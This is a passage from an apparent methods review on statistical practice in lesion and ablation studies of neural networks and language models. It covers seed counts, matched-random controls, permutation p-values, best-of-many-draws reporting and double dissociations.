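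The LSTM succeeded in 84.0 percent of attempts and the MLP in 58.9 percent, a difference of 25.1 points (95 percent interval 20.8 to 29.5). The number of seeds needed to detect smaller differences with 80 percent power depended strongly on the measure. The numbers in brackets apply when each network takes the test three times:

| Measure | 5-point difference | 10-point difference | 20-point difference |
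|---|---|---|---|
| Final success rate | 43 (36) | 11 (9) | 3 (3) |
| Average success during training | 9 (8) | 3 (2) | 2 (2) |
| Whether the network "acquired" the task | 369 (183) | 93 (46) | 24 (12) |

The last measure is a yes-or-no verdict that depends on two consecutive test scores passing a threshold. Noise accounted for an estimated 76 percent of its variance, and repeating the tests changed the verdict for 8 of the 30 LSTMs. Lesion studies that count a symptom as present above some cutoff could have the same problem. The 76 percent estimate is uncertain because the interval for the variance between seeds includes zero.

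Reveron-Fonseca concludes that no single number of seeds can be right for every study. The final success rate needed more seeds because it varied mainly between seeds, while the verdict needed more tests. Claims about new maps needed more maps. Estimating the difference to within 5 points would take 21 seeds for the 64 maps tested, but 178 if the claim extended beyond them. In a lesion study, masks would replace training seeds and prompts would replace maps. The same method applies there, but with different numbers, since these come from one task, one training algorithm and very small networks.

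An average can be precise and still be explained wrongly. In a second experiment with new seeds and new maps, the LSTM succeeded in 95.0 percent of attempts. An MLP of the same size succeeded in 91.7 percent when its input included the current time step, and a similar MLP without the time step succeeded in 65.1 percent. Most of the apparent advantage of memory therefore came from knowing the time, and running more seeds in the first experiment could not have shown this.

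### Rare collapses and long tails

An average over a few masks can miss severe damage that occurs only occasionally. If a mask causes a collapse with probability p, the chance of seeing at least one collapse in n masks is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95 percent chance, a study needs

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

| Probability of collapse | Masks for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|
| 25% | 11 |
| 5% | 59 |
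| 1% | 299 |
| 1 in 256 | 766 |

A 5 percent lesion of a matrix with one critical weight belongs in the second row, and a 25 percent lesion that must hit four particular neurons belongs in the last. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) recommends at least five seeds when a random lesion has a large or unexpected effect, which is enough to check whether one draw was typical. But five masks without a collapse are compatible, at the 95 percent level, with a collapse rate of up to 45 percent. After 59 masks without a collapse, that upper limit falls to 5 percent. Estimating a 5 percent collapse rate to within 2 percentage points takes about 460 masks.

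An experimenter who already knows which weight is critical can use far fewer masks by drawing some that include it and some that spare it, then adding s times the first group's average damage to 1 − s times the second's. In the earlier example, where one unit accounts for half the damage, one mask of each kind would match the precision of well over a thousand ordinary masks in estimating the mean damage.

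Rare collapses also invalidate the usual standard error. Suppose that 99 percent of masks do 1 point of damage and 1 percent do 1,000 points. The mean is 11 points, but nine out of ten studies with ten masks would draw only 1-point masks and measure a spread of zero. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a language model. Removing random sets of neurons usually did modest damage, but a few sets included neurons that the model depended on, and the measured spread kept growing with more draws. The paper therefore reports the difference from the average random set instead of using the spread as a unit. That average is also sensitive to extreme draws, so a study should show the individual results as well.

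Bootstrap intervals do not solve this. The bootstrap repeatedly resamples the existing results, with replacement, and measures how much their average varies. It requires no particular distribution, but it cannot produce a collapse that none of the original masks caused. Its intervals are also too narrow when there are few masks. Three results allow only ten different resamples, and the spread of their averages understates the standard error by 18 percent in root-mean-square terms.

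Colas and colleagues repeatedly divided runs of a single algorithm into two groups and tested for a difference. With small groups, the bootstrap falsely found one about 10 percent of the time instead of the intended 5 percent. They advise against using the bootstrap with fewer than 20 runs and prefer Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different spreads. A lesion study can do the same check by dividing many masks over one matrix into two groups, and it should resample whole masks rather than single answers.

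For any continuous distribution, the range from the smallest to the largest of six independent results has a 97 percent chance of containing the true median. This range does not measure the frequency of rare collapses, so a study that reports the median should also report how often damage exceeded a threshold chosen in advance.

### When to stop drawing

Drawing masks until a difference becomes significant produces too many false positives. If there is no true difference, a researcher who tests at the 5 percent level after each of five equal batches will still find a significant one about 14 percent of the time. The final estimate also tends to be too large, because the study stops when chance has pushed the measured difference up.

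The simplest remedy is to fix the number of masks in advance. If σ is unknown, the researcher can draw a pilot and use only its standard deviation s to set the total:

n = (t·s/h)²,

where h is the desired half-width of the 95 percent interval and t is the multiplier for the size of the pilot, which is 2.78 for five masks. With s = 4 and h = 2, the total is 31 masks, including the first five. This is almost twice the 16 needed when σ is known, but it allows for the possibility that the pilot underestimated the spread. For normally distributed results, the decision to continue does not bias the mean. With rare collapses it can, since a pilot that happens to miss them will suggest that few further masks are needed.

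Studies that need to check results along the way can use a test designed for that purpose. *AdaStop* (2023) compares reinforcement-learning agents in batches and continues until it can rank them at a chosen error level. Its theoretical guarantees for comparing average performance are still incomplete.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) proposes confidence sequences for experiments that intervene on a network's internal parts. These are intervals that all contain the true value at once, with a probability of at least 1 − α, however often the researcher looks. For results between 0 and 1, a simple version extends either side of the average by

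b_n = √( ln(π²n² / 3α) / 2n ).

With α = 0.05, b_n is 0.50 after 20 results, 0.26 after 100 and 0.09 after 1,000. If the sample size were fixed in advance, the same type of interval would be ±0.14 at 100 results. The simple version is therefore practical for a study that runs thousands of interventions that each take little compute, but it rules out almost nothing after 20 masks.

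## Random lesions as controls for a targeted lesion

A targeted lesion removes components that a researcher thinks matter for some ability. If the ability then fails, those components may be important, but any lesion of that size in that part of the network might have had the same effect. A matched-random lesion tests this second explanation. The researcher removes the same number of randomly chosen components, usually from the same layers, and compares the damage from the two lesions.

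In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Yongzhong Xu tested a language model with 124 million parameters on sequences in which a random pair of tokens, A B, appeared once and A appeared again at the end. The correct continuation was B, and the intact model predicted it 16.1 percent of the time. Removing six heads that Xu's search had selected lowered accuracy to 0.85 percent. Removing random heads from the same layers lowered it to 10.6 percent, and removing every head in those layers lowered it to zero. The random removal lowered accuracy by 5.5 points, and without that control the whole loss of about 15 points would seem specific to the six heads.

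### What to match

The choice of what to match determines which explanation the control can rule out:

| What the random lesion matches | Explanation it tests | Explanation it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Number of components | Removing this many components does the damage, wherever they are | The targeted components are in more sensitive layers |
| Number in each layer | These layers are sensitive to losing this many components | The targeted components are larger or more active |
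| Number of weights | Removing this many weights does the damage | The targeted weights are concentrated in a few matrices |
| Size of weights or activations | Any components this large or active would do the same | The targeted components disturb later layers more |
| Loss of overall performance | Any lesion this harmful would cause the same symptom | The two lesions harm performance in different ways |

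In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) located the units in each model that respond more strongly to sentences than to strings of non-words, and zeroed the top 0.125 to 1 percent. As a control, they zeroed the same number of random units from the rest of the model, without matching them by layer. If the language units are more common in some layers than in others, part of the difference between the two lesions' effects could come from which layers were lesioned.

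Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Thought Anchors*. They studied "receiver heads", which focus on particular earlier sentences in a model's reasoning. Because these heads are more common in late layers, the control removed as many other heads from each layer as the targeted lesion did.

The size of the removed weights can matter as much as their number. In the digit network of Lusch and colleagues, removing the smallest 69 percent of the weights did far less damage than removing a random 69 percent would. A fair control for a lesion of large weights should therefore also remove large weights.

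In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) zeroed about 1 percent of the models' weights, chosen for their importance in English, Chinese and French, and tested how well the models' activations predicted brain scans of people listening to a story. The correlation between predictions and scans fell by 60 percent. But in one model, perplexity also rose from 6.75 to about 3.8 million, so the lesion had destroyed its general ability to use language. The study therefore needed a control for overall performance, but its random lesions removed weights without regard to importance. This leaves open whether any equally destructive lesion would have the same effect on the predictions. Cui and colleagues acknowledge this and propose comparing lesions that harm language modelling equally.

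Matching controls to the target on more properties is not always better. If a head matters because it is unusually active, a control of equally active heads would hide its importance. Such a control is useful only for testing whether the head does something its activity alone doesn't explain.

### Xu's check of the random seed

Xu normally used one random set of heads per control, always from the same seed, and later checked whether these sets were typical. The check covered three models that use about a billion parameters for each token. The targeted set in each model included every head that paid at least ten times as much attention to the correct position as to an average one. Xu drew eight more random sets with the same number of heads in each layer, and measured accuracy on the same task:

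| Model | Intact (%) | Original random set (%) | Mean of eight further sets (%) | Standard deviation (points) | Range of the eight (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4.05 | 36.05 | 8.02 | 8.20 | 0.65–28.30 |
| OLMo 1B | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.12 | 0.40 | 0.75–1.95 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80 | 6.55 | 6.73 | 3.49 | 3.85–15.60 |

In Pythia 1B, removing the original random set of heads raised accuracy almost ninefold, while removing another set nearly eliminated the ability. Xu tried to find the cause of the rise by removing suspect heads on their own and by leaving them out of the original set, but neither test explained it.

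Xu concludes that one seed is enough when a random lesion has a small, one-sided effect, and that at least five are needed only when the effect is large or unexpected. The advice about small effects is unsafe because whether an effect looks small depends on the draw. If a quarter of random sets had a large effect, three in four researchers would draw a harmless set first and stop. At the 95 percent level, one harmless draw is compatible with up to 95 percent of random sets being harmful. The original draw in OLMo 1B was typical, but Xu could establish this only by drawing eight more.

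Many single draws together can provide better evidence than one draw. For instance, the random controls in Xu's six separately trained small models had almost no effect in any of 12 conditions.

The main results for the three larger models use stricter target sets of three or four heads, and each control is again a single draw. In Pythia 1B, removing the random heads left accuracy at 4.40 percent. Under the advice, this control is adequate, although random sets varied most in this model. In OLMoE, accuracy fell from 4.80 percent to zero without the targeted heads and to 1.30 percent without the random ones. Xu attributes the drop in the random control to the many heads with related functions in these layers, but one unlucky draw would give the same result. The drop is large enough that, under Xu's own rule, the control needs more seeds.

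Xu also reports the same three control values for lesions of eight or nine heads as for lesions of three or four, so the larger lesions probably have no control with the same number of heads.

### Counting random lesions that do as much damage

A simple test uses only the order of the results. If b of m random lesions do at least as much damage as the targeted one, then

p = (b + 1) / (m + 1).

If the targeted set were no different from a random set, the targeted lesion and the m random lesions would be equally likely to do the most damage, so the target would rank first with probability 1/(m + 1). The p-value counts the target as one of the lesions. If it were only the fraction of random lesions that did at least as much damage as the target, a target that did more damage than three random lesions would have p = 0, although this would happen by chance one time in four.

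| Random lesions | Smallest possible p | Upper limit for the share of random lesions that match the target, if none drawn does (95% level) | z-score needed for p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 95% | cannot be calculated |
| 3 | 0.25 | 63% | 3.4 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 26% | 1.9 |
| 19 | 0.05 | 15% | 1.8 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 3% | 1.7 |

A test at the 5 percent level needs at least 19 random lesions, and with exactly 19, the result is significant only if the targeted lesion does more damage than all of them. If 2 percent of all random lesions would do at least as much damage as the targeted lesion, a study with 19 draws would get a significant result 68 percent of the time, and one with 99 draws would do so 95 percent of the time.

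In Xu's check, removing the targeted heads lowered accuracy to between 0 and 0.05 percent, and in every model this was lower than the accuracy after removing any of the nine random sets. Ranking first out of ten sets gives p = 0.1 for each model. The three models together are more convincing, because the target would rank first in all three by chance only once in 1,000 times. Xu also chose the targets by their attention. Choosing them by the effect of removing them would have invalidated the test.

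However, these p-values may be too small, because Xu's random sets excluded the targeted heads. Suppose a layer has eight heads, one of them critical, and a researcher picks three at random as the target. The target has a 37.5 percent chance of including the critical head. When it does, random sets that exclude the target cannot include that head, so the target seems special even though the researcher picked it by chance. If the random sets may overlap with the target, 37.5 percent of them also include the critical head, and the comparison is fair. Excluding the target is reasonable for describing what the other heads do, but a significance test should allow overlap.

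Testing many targets takes far more draws because a Bonferroni correction divides the 5 percent level by the number of tests. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, each test must reach a p-value of 0.05/144, or 1/2,880. This requires at least 2,879 random lesions, even if none of them has as large an effect as lesioning the head. If the random lesions match the heads only in number of weights, the same 2,879 can be used for every head. If they must also match the layer, each of the 12 layers needs its own 2,879, or 34,548 in total.

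A researcher can safely stop early once a significant result has become impossible, but not as soon as p falls below 0.05. With a planned maximum of 99 draws, p can no longer get down to 0.05 after five random lesions have matched the target. If the target is no different from a random set, the test then takes about 20 draws on average. In the test of 144 heads, a single match rules a head out, so an ordinary head takes about nine draws on average.

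### Testing every alternative

When few random sets are possible, a researcher can test them all. Xu's three-head target in Pythia 1B has one head in layer 4 and two in layer 7. Each layer has eight heads, so there are 8 × 28 = 224 sets with this layout, including the target. Testing all of them gives an exact p-value, which can be as low as 1/224, or 0.004, and does not depend on a seed. OLMo 1B has 16 heads per layer, and its target has one head in each of three layers, which gives 4,096 sets. The four-head target in OLMoE gives 65,536, so sampling makes more sense there.

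Having few alternatives also limits how small the p-value can be. When the controls for one head of GPT-2 small are the other 143 heads, p cannot fall below 1/144, which is too large to pass the Bonferroni correction however much compute is used. This limit does not always matter. If removing one head in a layer of eight ends an ability and removing any of the other seven does not, the researcher has a complete answer for single heads in that layer, even though p is 1/8.

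### z-scores from a few draws

The p-value from the test above does not reflect how much more damage the targeted lesion does than the random ones. In *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, Keng and Sun (2026) removed single components from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and tested whether it chose the right definitions of medical terms. Removing one attention head lowered accuracy by 6.49 points. The largest loss from any of 10 random components was 0.20 points, or three of the 1,495 questions. The p-value is 1/11, or 0.09, and it would be the same if removing the head had lowered accuracy by only slightly more than 0.20 points.

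A z-score does use the size of the difference. It is the target's result minus the mean of the random lesions, divided by their standard deviation. Because a few draws determine the standard deviation poorly, the threshold has to be higher than the usual 1.64 for a one-sided test. For m random lesions with normally distributed results, it is

z = t √(1 + 1/m),

where t is the one-sided 5 percent threshold of the t-distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. With three random lesions, the target must be 3.4 standard deviations from their mean to reach p = 0.05, and 8.0 to reach p = 0.01.

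The results of random lesions are often far from normally distributed. In Pythia 1B, the original random set has a z-score of 3.4 relative to the other eight, although it was also chosen at random. A normal distribution with a known standard deviation would produce a value that high about 3 times in 10,000. The targeted heads have a z-score of only −1.0, although removing them abolished the ability, because accuracy cannot fall below zero and the high results of some random sets increase the standard deviation. Ranking the lesions by damage correctly puts the targeted one first.

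### How many random lesions studies use

The studies described here used between one and ten random lesions per control, apart from one that does not state the number:

| Study | What the control matches | Random draws per control | Smallest possible p |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlKhamissi and colleagues | Number of units | 3 for each model | 0.25 |
| Roll and colleagues | Number of weights | 3 | 0.25 |
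| Keng and Sun, groups | Number of components | 1 | 0.50 |
| Keng and Sun, single components | Number of components | 10 | 0.09 |
| Bogdan and colleagues | Number of heads in each layer | Not stated | – |
| Xu, main results | Number of heads in each layer | 1 | 0.50 |
| Xu, seed check | Number of heads in each layer | 9 | 0.10 |

Gong and colleagues, with 20 random controls, could reach 0.048.

A few random draws per model can be enough for a claim about models in general. AlKhamissi and colleagues tested ten models on three sets of language tests. Zeroing the top 0.125 percent of language units had a large average effect (0.8 standard deviations), while zeroing random units had a small one (0.1). Each model had three random sets of units for comparison. If the language units did more damage than all three in every model, the probability of that result by chance would be about one in a million.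 For a claim about a single model, three random sets could not give a p-value below 0.25.

Roll and colleagues lesioned all the key, gate or up matrices in the first 13 layers of Gemma-3-1B-IT, either completely or at a severity of 0.75. They compared each lesion with three control lesions that each zeroed the same number of weights, chosen at random. The intact model's answers had an average length of about 27.

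| Lesion | Length, targeted | Length, random | Answers with any symptom, targeted | Answers with any symptom, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key, 75% | 18.2 | 25.9 | 70% | 80% |
| Key, 100% | 2.9 | 26.9 | 80% | 83% |
| Gate, 75% | 22.1 | 29.1 | 100% | 88% |
| Gate, 100% | 1.0 | 26.5 | 90% | 97% |
| Up, 75% | 40.7 | 29.1 | 100% | 88% |
| Up, 100% | 1.0 | 26.5 | 90% | 97% |

Completely removing any of the three kinds of matrix made answers extremely short, while random lesions of the same size did not. In a separate table for the key matrices, Roll and colleagues report an average length of 27.3 for the random lesions, with a standard deviation of 1.0. The length under the targeted lesion is 24 standard deviations below that average, which is convincing even with three random draws.

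The results for symptoms are much weaker. Random lesions produced symptoms more often than the targeted ones in four of the six comparisons. When Roll and colleagues had Gemma 4 E2B rescore the answers, it rated 10 percent as off topic after complete key removal and 1.7 percent after random lesions, but with only 20 prompts, these are two answers out of 20 and one out of 60. The random lesions also match the targeted ones only in the number of weights. If the random weights are scattered across many matrices, each matrix still partly works, so the comparison cannot show whether losing key matrices is worse than losing other whole matrices.

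In *Thought Anchors*, the intact model's accuracy on mathematics problems was 64.1 percent. It fell to 27.7 percent after Bogdan and colleagues removed 512 receiver heads, out of 1,920 heads in total, and to 37.3 percent after they removed 512 control heads instead. The difference was significant (p = 0.02) in a t-test over 32 problems. The result therefore probably extends to similar problems, but the test does not measure how accuracy would vary with other sets of control heads. If accuracy varied between random sets with a standard deviation of 5 points, the difference of 9.6 points would be less than two standard deviations. The control heads were also not chosen entirely at random, because in late layers where most heads counted as receiver heads, Bogdan and colleagues used the heads with the lowest receiver scores.

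Keng and Sun removed up to 20 of the highest-ranked components together and compared this with removing random components, using one fixed seed. Removing 20 targeted components reduced accuracy on the definition task to the level of guessing, while removing random ones reduced it more gradually. They also tested whether the model could recognise jargon. In a version trained further on medical text, removing one of the 10 random components on its own lowered the score on this task by 1.10 points, while removing any one of the five highest-ranked components lowered it by at most 0.13. Keng and Sun take this as a sign that no single component is especially important for the task. It also suggests that their ranking missed components that matter more than those at the top.

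### Random controls for the parts of a circuit

A matched-random lesion tests a set as a whole, so a set can pass even if some of its members do little. When the six heads that Xu removed from the 124-million-parameter model were removed one at a time, performance fell by 5 to 10 points for each of three heads and by at most 1 point for each of the other three.

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, propose tests for circuits, which are sets of connected components that together perform a task. Three of the tests check whether a circuit has the properties of an ideal one:

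- Equivalence: the circuit performs as well as the full model on random inputs from the task.
- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the performance of the remaining network is unrelated to that of the full model.
- Minimality: every connection in the circuit is necessary.

The minimality test by Shi and colleagues uses a random control. They add connections to the circuit, remove a random connection from this inflated version, and measure the effect. They then compare this with the effect of removing a connection from the original circuit, and correct for the number of connections tested.

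The null hypothesis in this test is that the connection matters. Too few random comparisons therefore make it harder to identify unnecessary connections and easier for a circuit to pass. In the (b + 1)/(m + 1) test, by contrast, too few draws make it harder to support the researcher's claim.

Shi and colleagues applied their tests to six circuits from earlier research. Circuits built into a model by hand had the ideal properties, while those discovered in trained transformers had them to varying degrees.

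Random lesions in the same network are only one possible control for a targeted lesion. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out that several interpretability methods, including causal ones, can produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are still random, and argues that researchers should test their findings against explicit alternative hypotheses. For a targeted lesion, one such test is to repeat the whole search on an untrained network. If lesioning the heads found there also does more damage than lesioning matched-random heads, the same result in the trained network does not by itself show that training gave its heads their function.

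## When the best of many draws is reported

Researchers who draw many masks sometimes report the best result instead of the average. "Best" can mean the most damage, the clearest symptom or the closest match to a patient. Such a result depends on how many draws the researchers made. As with rare collapses, the chance that at least one of n draws meets a criterion is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance for a single draw. For a measurement such as accuracy, the expected maximum rises with every draw:

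| Draws | Chance of at least one match if p = 5% | Chance if p = 1% | Expected maximum of normal results, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% | 0 |
| 5 | 23% | 5% | 1.16 |
| 10 | 40% | 10% | 1.54 |
| 50 | 92% | 39% | 2.25 |
| 100 | 99% | 63% | 2.51 |

Picking the best draw also favours conditions with a large spread. Suppose that lesions of two matrices both lower accuracy by 20 points on average, with a standard deviation of 2 points for one matrix and 6 for the other. The most damaging of 50 draws would lower accuracy by about 24.5 points for the first and 33.5 for the second.

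### Matching the naming errors of stroke patients

Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026) reported the best of many draws as their main result in *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*. They damaged LLaVA 1.6, a model that answers questions about images, to see whether it could reproduce the errors of individual people with aphasia. Their 278 patients had taken the Philadelphia Naming Test, which asks for the names of 175 pictures. Each answer falls into one of seven categories: correct, related in meaning, similar in sound, related in both ways, unrelated, not a real word, or no response. A patient's profile is the number of answers in each category.

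Yang and colleagues tested the damaged models on the 158 pictures that the intact model named correctly, then scaled the counts up to 175. For each lesion, they randomly selected between 10 and 100 percent of the units in one of the 40 layers in the language part of the model. They multiplied each of those units' weights by 1 + ε, where ε is a normally distributed random number with a standard deviation between 1.1 and 2.0. Noise this strong reverses the sign of 18 to 31 percent of the affected weights. The 40 layers, ten proportions and ten noise levels gave 4,000 settings, and running 50 seeds for each produced 200,000 damaged models.

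A model matched a patient on a category if their counts differed by no more than two standard deviations, with the standard deviation calculated from how much 156 other people's counts changed when they took the test twice. This tolerance is generous for some categories. For non-words it is about 23, and the average patient produced only 14, so a model that produced none would match the average patient. Yang and colleagues called a match "high-quality" if it covered at least six of the seven categories.

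| How the damaged model was chosen for each patient | At least six categories | All seven |
|---|---|---|
| Best seed at the best setting | 97.8% | 79.5% |
| Best setting for a single seed (average over seeds) | 90.9% | 65.9% |
| Setting with the highest median over seeds | 59.4% | – |
| Median over seeds at the setting in the first row | 55.8% | 37.4% |
| One setting at random | 13.4% | – |

At the same settings, the best draw gave a high-quality match for 272 patients and the median draw for 155. For the other 117 of those 272 patients, at least half of the draws at the chosen setting failed to give a high-quality match. The third row shows that for 113 patients, none of the 4,000 settings gave a high-quality match in its median draw.

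Choosing the highest of 4,000 medians is also selection, though a milder form. The figure in the third row was 62.9 percent with 20 of the seeds and fell to 59.4 percent with all 50. A drop is expected, because medians over fewer seeds are noisier, so the highest of them is more inflated.

The search's failures are easier to interpret than its successes, because picking the best of many models favours a match. Six patients had no high-quality match among the 200,000 models. Four of them mostly gave real words that sounded like the right one, on average for 113 of the 175 pictures. In the layer most prone to such errors, they made up at most about 8 percent of the model's answers. This is good evidence that this kind of damage does not reproduce these four patients' kind of aphasia.

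### Why the seed seems to explain only 0.1 percent of the variance

Yang and colleagues report that the seed explains about 0.1 percent of the variance in matching, and conclude that the choice of seed has no practical influence. But each data point in that analysis is a patient's best match over all 4,000 settings with one seed, so the result means that a full search succeeds about equally often with any seed. It does not measure how much results vary between seeds at a single setting.

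Reporting the maximum over many settings hides most of that spread. The maximum of 4,000 independent, normally distributed results has about a third of the standard deviation of a single result. Here the maximum also cannot exceed seven categories, and most patients nearly reach that limit. Averaging over 278 patients then makes the seeds look even more alike.

The other 99.9 percent of the variance includes differences between patients, some of whom are much easier to match than others. Because every seed is used with the same patients, these differences add to the total variance without making the seeds differ. The problem shows in the F statistic, which was 0.285 but would be about 1 if each seed had its own random group of patients.

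A relevant analysis would compare the number of matched categories across seeds for one patient at one setting. Yang and colleagues partly address this elsewhere, reporting that the best seed at the chosen settings matched 6.77 categories on average, and the median seed 5.70.

### The case for reporting the maximum

One of the two main reasons Yang and colleagues give for reporting the maximum is that studies of aphasic naming normally report the best fit for each patient. Fitting a model's parameters to a patient is common in that field, but Yang and colleagues also choose the random draw. They describe the match as needing only three parameters (layer, proportion and noise level), but reproducing the best match also requires the seed, which determines which units are affected and the noise in every affected weight.

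Their second reason is that the maximum shows what the damaged model can do, while the median shows what it typically does. This is fair, and they report both. However, a larger search or a looser tolerance can also match more, so the maximum needs a comparison with an equally large search through profiles unrelated to language.

They also suggest that choosing specific units makes the simulation of individuals more precise, but a separate check gives little support for this. When they damaged only the units that responded most during picture naming, the median-based match rate was 58.3 percent, compared with 59.4 percent for randomly chosen units. They conclude that the three parameters, not the identity of the units, shape the results. If that is right, the best draw may fit a patient's seven counts without resembling the patient in any other way.

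A better defence, which Yang and colleagues do not make, is that each patient also has one particular lesion. Averaging over draws can give a result that no single lesion produces, for example when some masks hit a critical unit and the rest miss it. It is therefore right to compare individual patients with individual draws.

But this is a reason to compare a patient with the whole distribution of draws. If a setting produces lesions like the patient's, the patient should look like an ordinary draw from that setting. One matching draw in 50 is weak evidence of a resemblance, particularly when the researchers searched 4,000 settings to find it.

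The study's baselines do not settle the matter, because they involve much smaller searches. One baseline took the best of five random outputs from the damaged models and gave a high-quality match for 34.9 percent of patients. The other took the best of five artificial profiles and reached 25.8 percent. With a criterion of five categories, the two were almost equal, at 62.7 and 63.4 percent. Comparing the two baselines is fair because their searches are the same size, and it gives modest evidence that the model's profiles resemble those of patients. The exact meaning of the comparison is unclear, though, because the artificial profiles ignore correlations between categories according to the main text but preserve them according to the supplement.

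Neither baseline is comparable with the 97.8 percent from 200,000 attempts. The significance tests are even less balanced because they compare that figure with the 13.4 percent for a single random draw, giving a p-value of about 10⁻⁸⁸. Even if each artificial profile had only a 0.1 percent chance of matching a particular patient, a search through 4,000 of them would find a match 98 percent of the time.

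That calculation assumes the same chance for every patient, and taking the best of several draws helps less when the chances differ. If every patient had a 13.4 percent chance of matching a random draw, five draws would match 51 percent of them. The actual figure was 34.9 percent, because extra draws add little for patients who are easy to match and rarely match the hardest ones.

### Noise, ablation and zeroing

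Before the main experiment, Yang and colleagues compared three kinds of damage on a smaller group of 81 patients. They measured stability with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation between seeds divided by the mean. The intervals below come from the chi-squared formula for a standard deviation and treat the mean as known:

| | Noise | Ablation | Zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 10 | 6 | 9 |
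| Patients with a high-quality match | 65.4 ± 4.1 | 45.5 ± 5.7 | 43.9 ± 12.9 |
| Coefficient of variation | 5.3% | 9.5% | 23.6% |
| Approximate 95% interval | 3.6–9.7% | 5.9–23% | 16–45% |

The number of matches probably varies more between seeds with zeroing than with noise. With only six seeds, the variation for ablation could be close to that of either. Yang and colleagues infer that the choice of units matters a lot for zeroing and little for noise, but each seed's count is again the result of a search over settings. The search may also be smaller for zeroing, which has no noise level to vary, so 40 layers and ten proportions give at most 400 distinct settings. A smaller search finds fewer matches and is more sensitive to chance.

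The difference between ablation and zeroing is another reason for caution. Both silence the chosen units completely, and Yang and colleagues say the two methods differ mainly in implementation. If so, the methods should have the same spread, and the gap between 9.5 and 23.6 percent must come from chance or some other difference in the procedure.

The reported numbers also conflict. One table gives a match rate of 99.9 percent for noise, and another gives 80.7 percent, which corresponds to the 65.4 patients above. The supplement also states that the worst of the ten seeds matched 74 of the 81 patients. If that is correct, the 99.9 percent figure cannot be, because the average would be 99.1 percent even if the other nine seeds had matched all 81.

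In the main experiment, the coefficient of variation for noise was 1.0 percent, which Yang and colleagues call an improvement over the ten-seed analysis. The improvement more likely came from the larger group of patients or changes to the analysis, because using more seeds does not reduce the spread between them.

### Double dissociations from random lesions

Neuropsychologists had a similar dispute decades earlier about double dissociations, in which one lesion harms task B but spares task A, and another lesion does the reverse. The first result alone might only mean that B is the harder task. The second rules this out, so many researchers took such pairs as evidence that the two tasks depend on separate parts of the mind, or modules.

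Researchers usually publish the striking cases from a much larger pool of patients. Suppose random lesions of one network component harm two tasks equally on average. If scores on each task have a standard deviation of 10 points and a correlation of 0.8, the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of 10√(2 × 0.2), or 6.3 points. The largest difference in each direction would be about 14 points among 50 lesions and about 20 points among 1,000. Two such lesions, one in each direction, would form a double dissociation even though the component has no specialised parts.

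David Plaut examined this possibility in 1995, in a network that reads words by way of their meaning. The puzzle came from two patients, one who read 55 percent of abstract words and 36 percent of concrete ones, and another who read 13 percent of abstract words and 67 percent of concrete ones. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024) summarise his findings in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*. Damage to the connections from the letters mainly harmed abstract words, and damage to a loop that corrects the meanings mainly harmed concrete words. But random lesions of either pathway could produce either deficit. Plaut therefore examined the distribution of effects across lesions of equal size, which raised doubts about studies of single patients.

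Malharin and colleagues repeated the test in a simpler network with only two sets of connections. They trained it from ten starting points on 60 concrete and 20 abstract words, and made ten copies of each trained network. They damaged all 100 copies at eight levels, removing 10 to 80 percent of the connections in one set or the other. After damage to the connections from letters to meanings, most copies did worse on abstract words than on concrete ones, but at every level some did the reverse. After damage to the connections within the meaning layer, nearly all copies did worse on concrete words. Since they counted any difference in the right direction as a dissociation, however small, many of their dissociations may be much weaker than those in the two patients.

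*Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* (Juola and Plunkett, 1998) reports the largest set of lesions. The network had 200 hidden units and learned to form English plurals and past tenses. Juola and Plunkett lesioned one trained network 1,065 times, each time leaving a random 97 percent of its connections. Accuracy on each type of word followed a skewed bell curve, ranging from mild to severe damage. Some lesions spared regular verbs and harmed irregular nouns, and others did the reverse. Opposite patterns like these appeared for every combination of word types they plotted, although few lesions spared irregular verbs while severely harming regular ones. Juola and Plunkett conclude that double dissociations in such a network are "simply the expected tails of a standard bell curve".

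Two features of their experiment probably made the tails longer. They chose the stage of training at which the network made the most errors, because they expected the network to be most sensitive to damage then. The test also had only 26 irregular nouns, and the intact network got 20 of them right. If each of those 20 survived a lesion independently with a probability of 70 percent, the small number of words alone would give the score a standard deviation of 10 points.

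### Do double dissociations disappear in larger networks?

Bullinaria and Chater (1993), in *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks*, also found double dissociations, but doubted that they would occur in larger networks. They trained small networks on 256 input patterns, of which 224 followed a main rule and 32 followed a second rule. A typical network had 16 hidden units, about twice the minimum for the task. These are the strongest effects they found in it for four kinds of damage:

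| Damage | Errors on the main rule | Errors on the second rule |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one hidden unit | 0.9% | 50.0% |
| Removing another hidden unit | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Removing one connection | 0.4% | 50.0% |
| Removing another connection | 41.5% | 0.0% |
| Adding noise to the weights | 21.4% | 84.4% |
| Scaling all weights | 0.0% | 96.9% |

Single units and connections had large effects here without having any identifiable function. A chi-squared test also often overstated the significance of these effects. In 10,000 cases with completely random weights, it should have found about 10 dissociations with p below 0.001, but it found 293. The test assumes that errors on different patterns are independent, although the same weights produce all of them. On another task, based on parity, dissociations were much rarer than the test predicts.

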